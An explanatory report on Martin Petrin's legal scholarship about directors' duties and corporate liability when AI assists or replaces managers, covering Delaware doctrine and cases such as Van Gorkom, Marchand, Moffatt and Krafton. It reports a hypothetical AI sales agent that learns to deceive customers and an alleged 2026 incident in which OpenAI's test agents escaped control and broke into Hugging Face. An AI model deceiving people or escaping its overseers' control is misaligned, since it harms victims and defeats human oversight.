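# Martin Petrin on directors' duties and liability when AI manages companies

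## What do directors owe their company, and what does Petrin ask about AI?

A company's directors owe it legal duties, and a director who breaks them may in principle have to compensate it for the loss. A court applying these rules examines the directors' own conduct, including what they knew, what they read, whom they questioned and whether they stood to gain. Martin Petrin, a scholar of corporate law, has asked since 2019 what happens to these rules when software shapes a company's decisions or makes them on its own. Petrin (2024), in *The Impact of AI and New Technologies on Corporate Governance and Regulation*, describes today's law as largely a system for limiting "personal transgressions". A program cannot commit a personal transgression in that sense and has no money to pay damages, but a bad decision costs the company the same whether a person or a program made it.

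Petrin holds the Jarislowsky Dimma Mooney Chair in Corporate Governance at York University in Toronto, a joint post in the law and business schools, according to Osgoode Hall Law School's *Martin Petrin*. He was at University College London when he first wrote about AI and later held a chair at Western University in Ontario.

### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Petrin writes about several countries but usually starts with Delaware, the US state where most large American companies have their legal home. A Delaware company's board of directors manages the business or supervises the officers who do, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) calls both directors and officers "managers". Managers owe fiduciary duties, the duties of someone who acts on another's behalf, first to the company and secondarily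 to its shareholders.

Suppose a board approves the takeover of a rival for $500 million, and two years later the rival turns out to have been worth half that. The duty of care concerns how the directors made the decision. Before voting, they had to gather "all material information reasonably available to them", which here would include at least the rival's accounts and a serious estimate of its value. Directors also owe a duty of loyalty, which concerns whose interests they serve. A director who secretly owned shares in the rival and pushed the deal through to cash them in would breach that duty, even if the board had researched the deal thoroughly.

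The bad price alone does not make anyone liable. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Anyone who challenges the decision has to rebut that presumption, for instance by showing a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence in gathering the facts. If the challenger fails, the judge does not consider whether $500 million was too much. In *Ownership and Trust*, the Frankfurt law professor Katja Langenbucher (2025) connects the rule to responsibility, arguing that board members must fully own their decisions and that courts, in return, trust them to decide.

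If the directors in the example had not prepared properly, the company would have suffered the loss by paying $250 million too much, so the right to sue belongs to the company. But the board normally decides when a company sues, and few boards will sue themselves. A derivative claim therefore allows a shareholder to sue on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. The shareholder usually has to ask the board to act first, unless too many of the directors could not judge the matter impartially. Petrin says these suits are meant to deter misconduct and to compensate for it afterwards. Both purposes require a defendant who fears a lawsuit and has money to pay.

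Directors forfeit the protection of the business judgment rule when they decide without informing themselves. The standard example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), which Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* reprints at length. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, was close to retirement when he offered the company to the takeover specialist Jay Pritzker at $55 a share. He based the price on how much debt a buyer could pay off with Trans Union's own cash, and had no estimate of what the company was worth. Pritzker wanted an answer within three days. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for the next day without telling most of the directors why. At the meeting, he spoke for twenty minutes, and the finance chief told the board that his department's figures were not a valuation. The merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study it. The directors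 approved the sale after about two hours, and Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting, before he or any other director had read it.

The deal had points in its favor. The shares had been trading at about $38, four of the five outside directors were chief executives themselves, and nobody alleged fraud or self-dealing. The trial judge found for the directors, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed because it considered them grossly negligent in approving the sale on so little information. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely on their officers' reports, but the court held that it covers only "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that a few reasonable questions to Van Gorkom and the finance chief would have shown the directors how little they had to rely on. The same distinction arises when the report is an AI system's output.

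*Van Gorkom* was a class action rather than a derivative claim, because Trans Union was being bought and a low price hurt its shareholders directly.

### Why managers seldom pay

The decision was controversial. According to Open Casebook, it is the only case in which Delaware courts made directors without a conflict of interest pay damages for breaching the duty of care. The price of directors' liability insurance rose sharply, and the Delaware legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of its corporation law, which lets a company's charter exempt its directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care. Such clauses are now standard, but they protect only directors who acted in good faith.

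Plaintiffs tend to lose even when the clause plays no part. In 1995 Disney hired the talent agent Michael Ovitz as its president. It fired him without cause fourteen months later, with severance worth about $130 million. Shareholders brought a derivative claim against Ovitz and the directors. Some of the evidence resembled that in Trans Union. The committee that approved Ovitz's pay met for an hour, with other business on the agenda, and had a summary of the terms but no draft contract. But two directors and an outside pay consultant had worked through the numbers beforehand. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court held, without relying on Disney's charter clause, that the directors had met the ordinary standard of care. The casebook's editor reports that some people call this field the "law of director non-liability", and doubts that a Delaware court would hold even Trans Union's directors liable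 today.

Petrin accepts the point, describing successful actions against managers in the Singapore article as "infrequent and difficult in many jurisdictions". This matters to his later argument because it is easier to give up a form of liability that seldom makes anyone pay. But counting only judgments understates the burden of litigation on directors. Disney's directors won, but only after nine years of litigation and a 37-day trial.

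### The duty to oversee

Many corporate disasters happen without any board decision, when someone lower down breaks the law or lets a danger grow and the directors never hear of it. Delaware courts handle these cases under the oversight duty, which goes back to the *Caremark* decision of 1996. The duty requires managers to set up and maintain internal controls that alert them to risks and lawbreaking, and to respond to the warnings. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable for oversight failures when they either "utterly" failed to put any reporting system in place, or had a system and "consciously" failed to monitor it.

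The words "utterly" and "consciously" make the test hard to meet. A board with a mediocre reporting system has not utterly failed to set one up, and a board that misread a warning has not consciously ignored it. The plaintiff has to show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their duty, as the DealLawyers.com blog explains in *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019). For this reason the courts class an oversight failure as a breach of loyalty. A charter clause that wipes out damages for carelessness defeats most claims about care, but it does not protect a director who acted in bad faith. Even so, very few plaintiffs can prove an oversight claim. *What Is Oversight?* (2019), by Richards, Layton & Finger, which defended two of the directors in the best-known recent case, ranks these claims among the most difficult in corporate law.

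That case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In 2015 listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people, and the company recalled everything it had sold, shut all its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce. The trial court dismissed a shareholder's derivative claim against the directors, but the Supreme Court revived it in a unanimous opinion that Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) summarises. Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) lists the lack of a board committee for food safety among the allegations that counted against the board. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was "essential and mission critical". The standard sounds modest because, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) reports it, directors must "try" to put in place a reasonable system for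 monitoring the company's central compliance risks. The court held only that the allegations, if true, were enough for the case to go on, and did not find that Blue Bell's directors had breached their duty.

Petrin reads *Marchand* and later decisions as signs that courts may be becoming more open to oversight claims when the risk is central to the business. He thinks this may help plaintiffs when a company's business is built on AI. For example, a driverless taxi firm would have about as much reason to monitor its driving software as Blue Bell had to monitor for listeria. But when he wrote in May 2026, nobody had tested the oversight duty on AI in a Delaware court.

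Directors' duty of care comes from statute in the UK and Canada and from case law in Delaware. Section 174 of the UK Companies Act requires directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and section 122(1)(b) of the Canada Business Corporations Act requires much the same of directors and officers. As worded, both statutes make ordinary carelessness enough for a breach, while Delaware courts look for gross negligence. Section 173 of the UK Act also requires directors to exercise independent judgment, and a board that simply does what its software recommends might fail to do so.

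### AI that assists and AI that replaces

Petrin's first article on the subject, *Corporate Management in the Age of AI*, published in the *Columbia Business Law Review* in 2019, is a thought experiment. He assumes that AI will become able to run companies and works out what would follow for boards, for liability and for the purposes that companies pursue. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that he takes no normative stance in the article. He updated the argument in an August 2023 lecture at the National University of Singapore, which became the 2024 Singapore article and covers ChatGPT and the early evidence on whether such systems can do strategic work. In *AI, New Technologies, and Corporate Governance*, an article for the *Seattle University Law Review*, Petrin (2024) turned to companies that come to depend on outside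 suppliers for their AI.

Two companion papers followed in 2026, and Petrin introduces them together in *Corporate Accountability for AI*. *When AI Hurts*, forthcoming in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, covers companies' liability to outsiders harmed by their AI. Petrin favours entity liability, which rests on the organisation's own failure and doesn't require proof that a particular person did wrong. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* covers managers' duties, and in it he argues that managers can learn from outsiders' lawsuits what they have to guard against.

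In 2019 Petrin separated a phase in which AI assists human managers from a later one in which it replaces them, and his answers differ between the two. While AI only assists, there is still a human defendant, and a court can ask that person what it asked Trans Union's board, which is what they read and why they believed it. The difficulty is deciding how much work directors can hand over before they are no longer doing their job. In the later phase, Petrin expects what he calls fused management, in which one system does the work of both the board and the executives. With no human manager left to sue, managers' liability would have to end or fall on another defendant, such as the business that developed the software. His discussion of assistance is mostly about existing law, but replacement is still a prediction, and he points out that in most countries a company cannot yet lawfully appoint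 a machine to its board.

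## Who is liable when a company's AI harms outsiders?

Suppose a pharmacy chain lets an AI agent handle repeat prescriptions, and the agent doubles a patient's dose. The patient sues the chain, rather than its staff, for damages under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Because a company has no mind or body of its own, courts have traditionally looked for a person who did wrong and treated that person's wrong as the company's, which lawyers call attribution.

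Whether the wrong counts as the chain's own depends on who that person is. A chief executive who ordered the rollout knowing that the agent misread doses would count as the chain's "directing mind", and the wrong would be the chain's own. This doctrine comes from *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum*, a 1915 House of Lords decision. If a pharmacist had ignored an alert, the chain would be vicariously liable, which means it would answer for its employee's wrong without having done anything wrong itself. According to Petrin, a company in Canada or the UK is liable in tort only in one of these two ways, except under strict liability, where fault does not matter.

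Now suppose that the chain bought a well-reviewed system, tested it on thousands of old prescriptions and had pharmacists check samples of its work, but the agent made an error with a combination of drugs that nobody had thought to test. Nobody chose the double dose or was negligent, because negligence means failing to guard against a harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The claim against the chain fails because there is no human wrong to attribute to it. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes the same difficulty with agents that plan and carry out long tasks, where the user may not have chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have foreseen it. The patient could instead sue the developer over a defective product, but Petrin points out that foreseeability plays a part in that claim too.

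Even when someone did make a mistake, the victim has to prove it. In 2015 an assembly robot at a car plant entered an area it was not supposed to enter and killed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies. Diamantis (2021) recounts in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that her husband had to look for some earlier careless act that led to her death, because he could not simply argue that one of the companies had killed her. One of the five won summary judgment in 2019, and none of the others had settled when Diamantis wrote.

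### How often does nobody answer for the harm?

Petrin thinks that cases like the untested drug combination are rare because harm can generally be traced to a company's failure in design, training, testing, warning, selection, deployment or supervision. The patient's lawyer would ask why the chain let software change a dose without a pharmacist's approval, which was a decision made by people. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) partly supports Petrin, finding that AI largely fits traditional law despite the common assumption that it is disruptive.

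Petrin concedes two narrow accountability gaps. The first arises when everyone connected with the AI took reasonable care and an unforeseeable harm still happened. The second concerns offences that require intent or knowledge. If an AI sales agent learns that lying to customers raises sales, and nobody at the company told it to lie or knew that it did, the customers have lost money to something very like fraud, but no person had the required intent or knowledge. Petrin adds that this second gap is real only if the victims cannot sue for negligence instead.

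Petrin does not count such cases, so his description of them as "rare" rests on his reading of the case law. *When AI Hurts* groups the decisions by whether the AI supplied information, created a risk or made a delegated decision, and finds that judges looked at the organisation's conduct in all three groups. The four most relevant cases reached very different stages of litigation.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying after a grandmother's death, to buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount later. Air Canada's policy did not allow that, and it refused the refund. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia small-claims tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision was final and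 on the merits, but it does not bind other courts. The tribunal did not look for a careless employee before holding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This fits poorly with Petrin's account of Canadian law, in which a company's fault has to start with a person, but it supports his case for reform.

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025, when a Georgia court granted it summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely wrote that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and did not publish it. OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes counted in its favour. Petrin interprets the decision as a refusal to hold developers liable merely for releasing a system they know can err.

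In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of Megan Garcia's claims against the chatbot company, Google and others, but did not decide who was liable. Garcia had sued after the suicide of her teenage son, a heavy user of one of the company's chatbots. Petrin writes that the court "found" that the companies had created a foreseeable risk and therefore owed a duty of care, but on a motion to dismiss the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties have since settled, so her allegations will not be tested at trial.

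Petrin lists *Benavides v. Tesla* among the claims that courts allowed to proceed. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Florida while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her companion. In August 2025 a jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

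Two of the four plaintiffs won judgments, one several hundred thousand times larger than the other. None of the cases involved an agent doing something its maker could not have anticipated. Chatbots that make things up and drivers who stop watching the road were already familiar problems when these people were harmed. The decisions support Petrin's claim that courts can cope with ordinary AI failures, but they hardly test how wide the gaps are.

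### Personhood, agency and strict liability

Legislators could close the gaps by making an AI system a legal person that victims can sue. Petrin accepts that this is feasible but wants to avoid it. People and companies could blame the system to avoid liability, much as Air Canada tried to do with a chatbot that was not a legal person. Somebody would also have to define the system's rights, standard of care and state of mind, and find a way to punish it. Diamantis notes that algorithms have no "bodies to jail and pocketbooks to pay". Petrin also doubts that victims would gain much, since courts can already reach assets under an AI system's control.

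Petrin ranks legal agency higher because it would place liability on a defendant with money. If the law treated the prescription agent as an employee, the pharmacy chain would be liable for what the agent did. If the system had enough authority, a court might even treat it as the company's directing mind. But present law generally reserves these roles for humans and legal entities, and Petrin sees no sign that courts want to change that. A court would also have to decide whether the software had committed every element of the wrong and had done so within its assigned tasks.

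Diamantis tries to keep the benefits of agency without arguing about what an algorithm is. He says companies act through employees because they control and benefit from what employees do. Where a company controls and benefits from an algorithm in the same way, the law should treat the algorithm's conduct as the company's own. Petrin cites Diamantis's later article *Employed Algorithms* (2023) for a more detailed version of this argument. On this view, the pharmacy chain itself doubled the dose, so the patient does not have to find a pharmacist to blame. In earlier work, Diamantis proposed inferring a company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, whether people or software produced them. An AI sales agent's lies to ten thousand customers would then be evidence of the company's own intent. This proposal does more to close the intent gap than anything Petrin offers, although it could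 make a company guilty of a fraud that nobody in it knew about.

Strict liability would close the other gap, because the company would pay even if it had been careful. Petrin cites Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, among the writers who have revived the idea. Weil argues for it in *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, comparing the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, to keeping a pet tiger. A tiger's owner owes compensation for a bite however good the cage was, because keeping tigers is uncommon and stays dangerous even when the owner takes care. Under strict liability, victims would not need to work out what went wrong inside a system that its own developers do not fully understand. Developers would also have a reason to worry about dangers that no court would yet call foreseeable.

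Petrin argues that AI is not inherently dangerous and that its risks depend on how it is used, so a general rule of strict liability would treat a spelling checker like an autonomous weapon. Drawing on his 2019 book with Barnali Choudhury, he also doubts that strict liability for corporate harms is as efficient and fair as its supporters expect. These arguments weigh against strict liability for all AI, but Weil's proposal is much narrower. Petrin accepts that strict liability may suit narrow applications, so the disagreement is over whether building frontier systems is one of them. His point that AI has varied uses does not settle this, since one frontier model can have both harmless and dangerous uses.

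### Fault without a culprit

Petrin instead wants entity liability, under which courts would ask whether the enterprise as a whole met an objective standard of care. He builds on collective scienter, an idea that some US courts already accept. Scienter is the legal term for guilty knowledge, and the collective version adds together what different employees knew and treats the total as the company's knowledge. Petrin cites suits against DuPont (2000) and Ford (2002) for this and similar approaches.

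In the pharmacy, the purchasing team might know that nobody had tested the agent on patients with kidney disease, while branch staff knew they had hundreds of such patients. Neither group knew what the other knew, and perhaps no individual was careless. Under entity liability, the chain would still be liable because it held both facts and did nothing.

This solves a real problem, but it doesn't close the two gaps that Petrin identifies. If the chain as a whole took reasonable care, it met the standard and the patient still gets no compensation. Collective scienter also requires some human knowledge to combine, so it can't be established if nobody at the company knew anything about the sales agent's lies. Petrin accepts that gaps would remain and expects targeted reforms to deal with them.

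Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes two such reforms for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots and agents. He shares Petrin's preference for negligence over strict liability, partly because negligence better accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to others. Under strict liability, a developer who had to pay for all the harm but collected only part of the benefit might hold back a model worth releasing.

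His first change would widen the duty of care so that victims could recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The customers of the lying sales agent could then sue its developer for negligence. He would also borrow a malfunction doctrine from product liability. If a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, the victim could go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Holbrook's husband needed something like this, although his case involved a factory robot rather than a foundation model. Under Petrin's scheme, courts would know whose failure to look for, but victims would get less help finding the evidence.

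Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer that investigates and discloses its model's dangers may be creating evidence for future lawsuits against it, so tort law can discourage research that everyone else depends on. This warning applies to Petrin's approach as well. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs to be backed by regulation before models are released, with government bodies or independent experts checking the developers' work.

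### When do managers pay outsiders themselves?

American courts do not hold managers liable to outsiders merely for holding office, as Petrin (2010) explains in *The Curious Case of Directors' and Officers' Liability for Supervision and Management*. Most ask whether the manager took part in the wrong, which includes ordering it, approving it, or voting for the board decision that led to the harm. Some also hold managers liable for negligently ignoring a danger they should have known about. Others ask whether the manager broke a duty owed personally to the victim. Courts can also disregard the company's separate existence when it is merely somebody's instrument, and some statutes, such as those on pollution and food safety, make managers liable if they could have influenced the violation.

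Personal liability can be ruinous. Petrin mentions a president and chief executive who was personally liable for over $132 million for mismanagement. In another case, an intruder attacked a woman in her home, and California's Supreme Court let her sue the board members of her condominium association over their decision not to provide adequate lighting. The supervision cases he found all involved closely held companies, which have few shareholders, but he notes that the same rules apply to large listed companies.

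Petrin thinks many of these decisions are wrong because managers generally owe the duty to supervise to their company, and a court that lets outsiders sue over it bypasses the protections of corporate law. He proposed changing the law so that managers who breach such an internal duty pay outsiders only if they acted fraudulently or meant to cause harm. For duties owed directly to outsiders, he would require at least gross negligence. The existing law he described was harsher on managers.

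In the pharmacy example, a director who never asked how the agent was tested would have breached a duty to the chain, not to the patient. The patient would sue the chain, and its shareholders could then try a derivative claim against the director, which would face the usual obstacles. Petrin acknowledged in 2010 that some victims would go unpaid if the company was insolvent, but judged this an acceptable tradeoff.

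One of his reasons was that a company "should always bear the full cost of its business" because it also takes the profits. He was arguing about how to divide the cost between a company and its managers, but the same reasoning supports strict liability. If the company should bear the full cost, it is hard to see why the pharmacy chain's patient should bear any of it, even though the chain was careful.

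### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta's claims are still allegations. Petrin wrote his chapter before the break-in, so any application of his scheme to it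 is this report's, not his.

Petrin's scheme points to OpenAI as the liable party. The company both built and ran the agents, so a court would not have to divide responsibility between a developer and an operator. The alleged failures are also the kind Petrin expects courts to find. Bonta says that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. He also says that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. If Bonta is right, a court could find that the organisation had fallen short without deciding which engineer should have noticed.

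OpenAI's best argument that this case falls into the liability gap for unforeseeable harm would be that nobody could have predicted this particular attack. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only incidents from before the break-in could have warned anybody about it, so the signs from the preceding weeks are better evidence than that total.

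The lack of intent is a more serious problem. A person who broke into another company's computers could expect a criminal charge, and hacking offences generally require intent or knowledge. Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models, which does not mean it wanted them to attack anyone. Under collective scienter, a court might combine what the testers knew with what the people watching the agents saw, but that would show knowledge of a risk rather than an intention to break in. Diamantis would count the agents' conduct as OpenAI's own. Bonta avoids the problem by suing over dangerous practices and misleading promises about safety.

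His suit also might not compensate Hugging Face in full. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that he is asking for the return of money lost through OpenAI's practices and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, so the court orders and the profits matter more. Hugging Face would probably have to sue for its other losses itself. If those losses are purely financial, Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care would help. His malfunction doctrine would also help, since the agents did something that would be a crime if a person had done it.

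Bonta's complaint names two OpenAI entities and up to a hundred unidentified "Does", but no manager. That fits Petrin's 2010 proposal, under which managers who supervised the tests poorly would breach a duty to OpenAI, not to Hugging Face. Florida, by contrast, named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant when it sued the company on June 1, 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation among the claims. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated expert warnings and falsely assured users that the product was safe. Under Petrin's proposal, the fraud claim against Altman could go ahead, but the negligence claim would need proof that he personally owed ChatGPT's users a duty and breached it through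 gross negligence.

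## How far may human directors rely on AI, and when must they use it?

Petrin regards managers' use of AI as uncontroversial in itself and says it doesn't change their duties. But a director can breach the duty of care by trusting AI too much. It is hard to know where acceptable reliance stops, and judges have said very little about it. Petrin thinks a director could also breach the duty by not using AI, once its use is commonplace and demonstrably brings much better results or real savings.

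### Why AI is harder to rely on than an expert

Petrin, following the legal scholar Alfred Cowger, describes three problems with a "black box", a system whose workings its users can't inspect. Managers may not know the tool's design or the data behind it. They may not be sure that its information was accurate and complete, or that its answer is right. They also may not see its reasoning, including any alternatives it rejected.

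An example in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher 2024) shows why the hidden reasoning matters. A board planning to list its company wants to predict the share price. A conventional model compares the company's return on equity with that of similar listed firms, a comparison that a director can follow and dispute. A machine-learning system might instead find that the chief executive's looks or the hours of sunshine predict the price, and the board might never learn this. A director could ask a human analyst why looks should matter, but the system can at best list its variables and their weights. Langenbucher therefore concludes that it resembles neither a calculator nor an expert. Chatbots now seem more like experts than they did when she wrote, because they answer follow-up questions at length, but a fluent explanation may not describe how the system reached its figure.

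Petrin nevertheless borrows from the law on expert advice. Directors must use the AI's output in good faith, make sure the question is within the tool's competence, and select the tool with reasonable care. They must also examine the output critically, in light of their own knowledge and other sources. This last requirement matters most, because a board could choose a good tool and ask it a suitable question without knowing why it gave its answer. German courts already require something similar for human advice. In a case that Langenbucher recounts, executives had relied on a law firm's advice for a capital increase that turned out to be illegal. The court held that they should have checked for themselves whether the advice was plausible.

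Directors who meet Petrin's conditions for relying on AI still lack the protection they would have if they relied on a human expert. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reliance on "any other person" whom the company selected with reasonable care, on matters that the directors reasonably believe are within that person's expertise. Software is not an officer, an employee or a person, so Petrin concludes that the section does not cover AI tools. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, reads Australia's equivalent the same way. Directors who rely on AI without this protection have not necessarily done anything wrong, but they must defend their reliance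 under the ordinary duty of care.

The business judgment rule may still protect directors who rely on AI, but according to Petrin, they lose that protection if a court treats their reliance as a failure to inform themselves. Bell finds it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts a bot's recommendation could use the Australian version of the rule. That version requires a conscious decision and a rational belief that the decision serves the company, and a belief is not rational if the director has no arguable reasoning to support it.

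### One takeover, four boards

Suppose a Delaware company again pays $500 million for a rival worth half that, and this time bases the price on an AI valuation. Whether the directors would be liable depends on what they checked.

On the first board, the chief executive pastes the rival's public accounts into a general-purpose chatbot the night before the meeting. The directors approve the resulting valuation in twenty minutes without asking where it came from. Nobody chose the tool carefully or considered whether it could value a company, so a court could well find gross negligence and refuse to apply the business judgment rule. Even then, the usual charter clause would probably protect the directors from damages if they had acted in good faith.

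On the second board, the finance chief presents the valuation as his department's work and doesn't mention that AI produced it. Section 141(e) covers an officer's report, so directors who asked sensible questions and got sensible answers would have a good defence. The finance chief would be more exposed to liability, because the section protects only board members. If the directors knew about the AI, they might also have to consider whether he was competent to use it. Bell suggests that directors in Australia might have to do this, and recommends that boards require management to disclose when it has used AI and how it verified the results.

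The third board tested its valuation system on past deals before buying it. The directors confirmed that its inputs included the rival's debts, had the finance chief rerun it assuming slower growth, and compared the result with an investment bank's estimate of $480 million. They met all of Petrin's conditions, so the business judgment rule should protect them even though they overpaid and can't say exactly how the system weighed each input.

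The fourth board does the same, but the bank's estimate is $300 million and the directors follow the system anyway. If they found that the bank had overlooked a valuable patent, they had a reason of their own. The case is harder if their only reason was that the system had been more accurate than the bank on fifty earlier deals. Langenbucher raises this problem using the example of a board that doubts a candidate for a vacant seat but believes that the AI judges people better. She asks whether the decision is still the board's own and leaves the question open. A good track record is a rational ground for trusting an adviser, and it would be odd for the law to prefer a worse estimate because a director understood it. Petrin requires directors to examine the AI's output critically, but he doesn't say what they should do when the examination leaves them unsure and the system is usually right.

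A recent Delaware case, *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* (2026), resembles the first board more than the fourth. In Bell's account, the South Korean games company Krafton had bought the studio behind *Subnautica* and would owe a further $250 million if a sequel sold well. Krafton's lawyers warned its chief executive that firing key employees for cause would not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. He consulted ChatGPT instead, followed most of its recommendations and later deleted the chat logs. The court held that Krafton had breached the agreement by dismissing the employees without valid cause and improperly taking control of the studio. This was a contract dispute, so the judge did not decide whether the chief executive had breached his duties to Krafton. But he disregarded competent human advice in favour of a chatbot's, which would make it harder to argue that he had exercised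 careful judgment.

Montagnani and Passador want directors to prove more than Petrin does. In their 2026 working paper, *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, they argue that courts should defer to boards only where AI supports human judgment and doesn't replace it. They want to see evidence such as records of deliberation and procedures for handling anomalous outputs. They say in the paper that they propose no new fiduciary duties and no reform of the business judgment rule. Yet in their January blog post, *Fiduciary Duties and the Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the AI Act*, they announce "two novel fiduciary duties" and a revised rule that protects only directors who can demonstrate "informed stewardship". That would be a real change in Delaware, where the challenger now has to rebut a presumption in the directors' favour. The third board would do well under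 either version. A board that asked equally good questions but kept no record of them could win under current law but lose under the blog post's version.

### A prison sentence, a job search and a casino

To find the limits of delegation, Petrin draws on three court decisions. None of them held a director liable for using AI.

Petrin infers from *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin criminal case, that managers may consider AI outputs in high-stakes decisions if there are safeguards and a human makes the final judgment. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to charges that included fleeing from police, and received six years in prison. The sentencing judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him likely to reoffend. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the program's maker kept its method secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the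 judge had independent reasons for it. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, accompanied by written warnings about their limits, but not to let a score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs, and that the software's screening discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let central parts of his case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. Petrin thinks the 2024 decision can be read as more permissive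 than *Loomis*, because the judge objected only to the process and outcomes, not to AI making the decisions. He accepts that the decision rests on anti-discrimination statutes and may not extend further.

Neither case is much help in deciding what boards may do. A criminal defendant has a constitutional right to due process, and a judge can't leave the sentence to a clerk, whereas directors delegate all the time and corporate law lets them act on gut instinct. In *Mobley*, the employers were not defendants, and the judge did not have to decide whether they could delegate hiring to software. She treated the delegation as a reason the supplier might be liable. Discrimination law can also condemn a hiring process for its results, but under the business judgment rule courts ignore a bad result if the directors prepared properly. A test based on acceptable outcomes is therefore a poor fit for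 the duty of care. Petrin is still right that boards may not rubber-stamp AI, but the rule in *Van Gorkom* against blind reliance on officers supports that conclusion better.

*ASIC v Bekier* (2026) is much closer because it was about directors. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, sued executives and directors of the casino operator Star Entertainment over money-laundering risks. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), the court found in March that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duty of care. Among other failings, they had not properly told the board about customers' use of Chinese bank cards to fund gambling. The court cleared the seven non-executive directors, and ASIC did not appeal. Bekier later received a A$700,000 penalty and a six-year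 ban from managing companies, and Martin received a A$400,000 penalty and a seven-year ban. Both filed appeals on July 14, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026).

Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of AI in corporate governance* that AI came up because the directors argued in their defence that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when crucial papers arrived minutes before it began. Justice Michael Lee replied that boards control what they receive and can't plead an inability to cope. He suggested that "principled and transparent" use of new technology might ease the burden, but warned against substituting AI summaries for careful reading, writing that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". He also told boards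 to adopt formal policies on AI rather than "wink at" directors' private use of it.

The case concerned failures that predated ChatGPT, so these remarks were not needed to decide it and do not bind later courts, but they are the most direct judicial guidance Petrin has. They also show how differently the law treats people and software. In the same judgment, which Bell quotes, Lee said that directors may rely on managers' information "without verification" unless they know, or should know, of a reason not to, but must examine for themselves important matters that fall specifically to the board. A director can therefore trust the finance chief's summary of a routine report more readily than a chatbot's summary of the same report, even if the chatbot's is more accurate.

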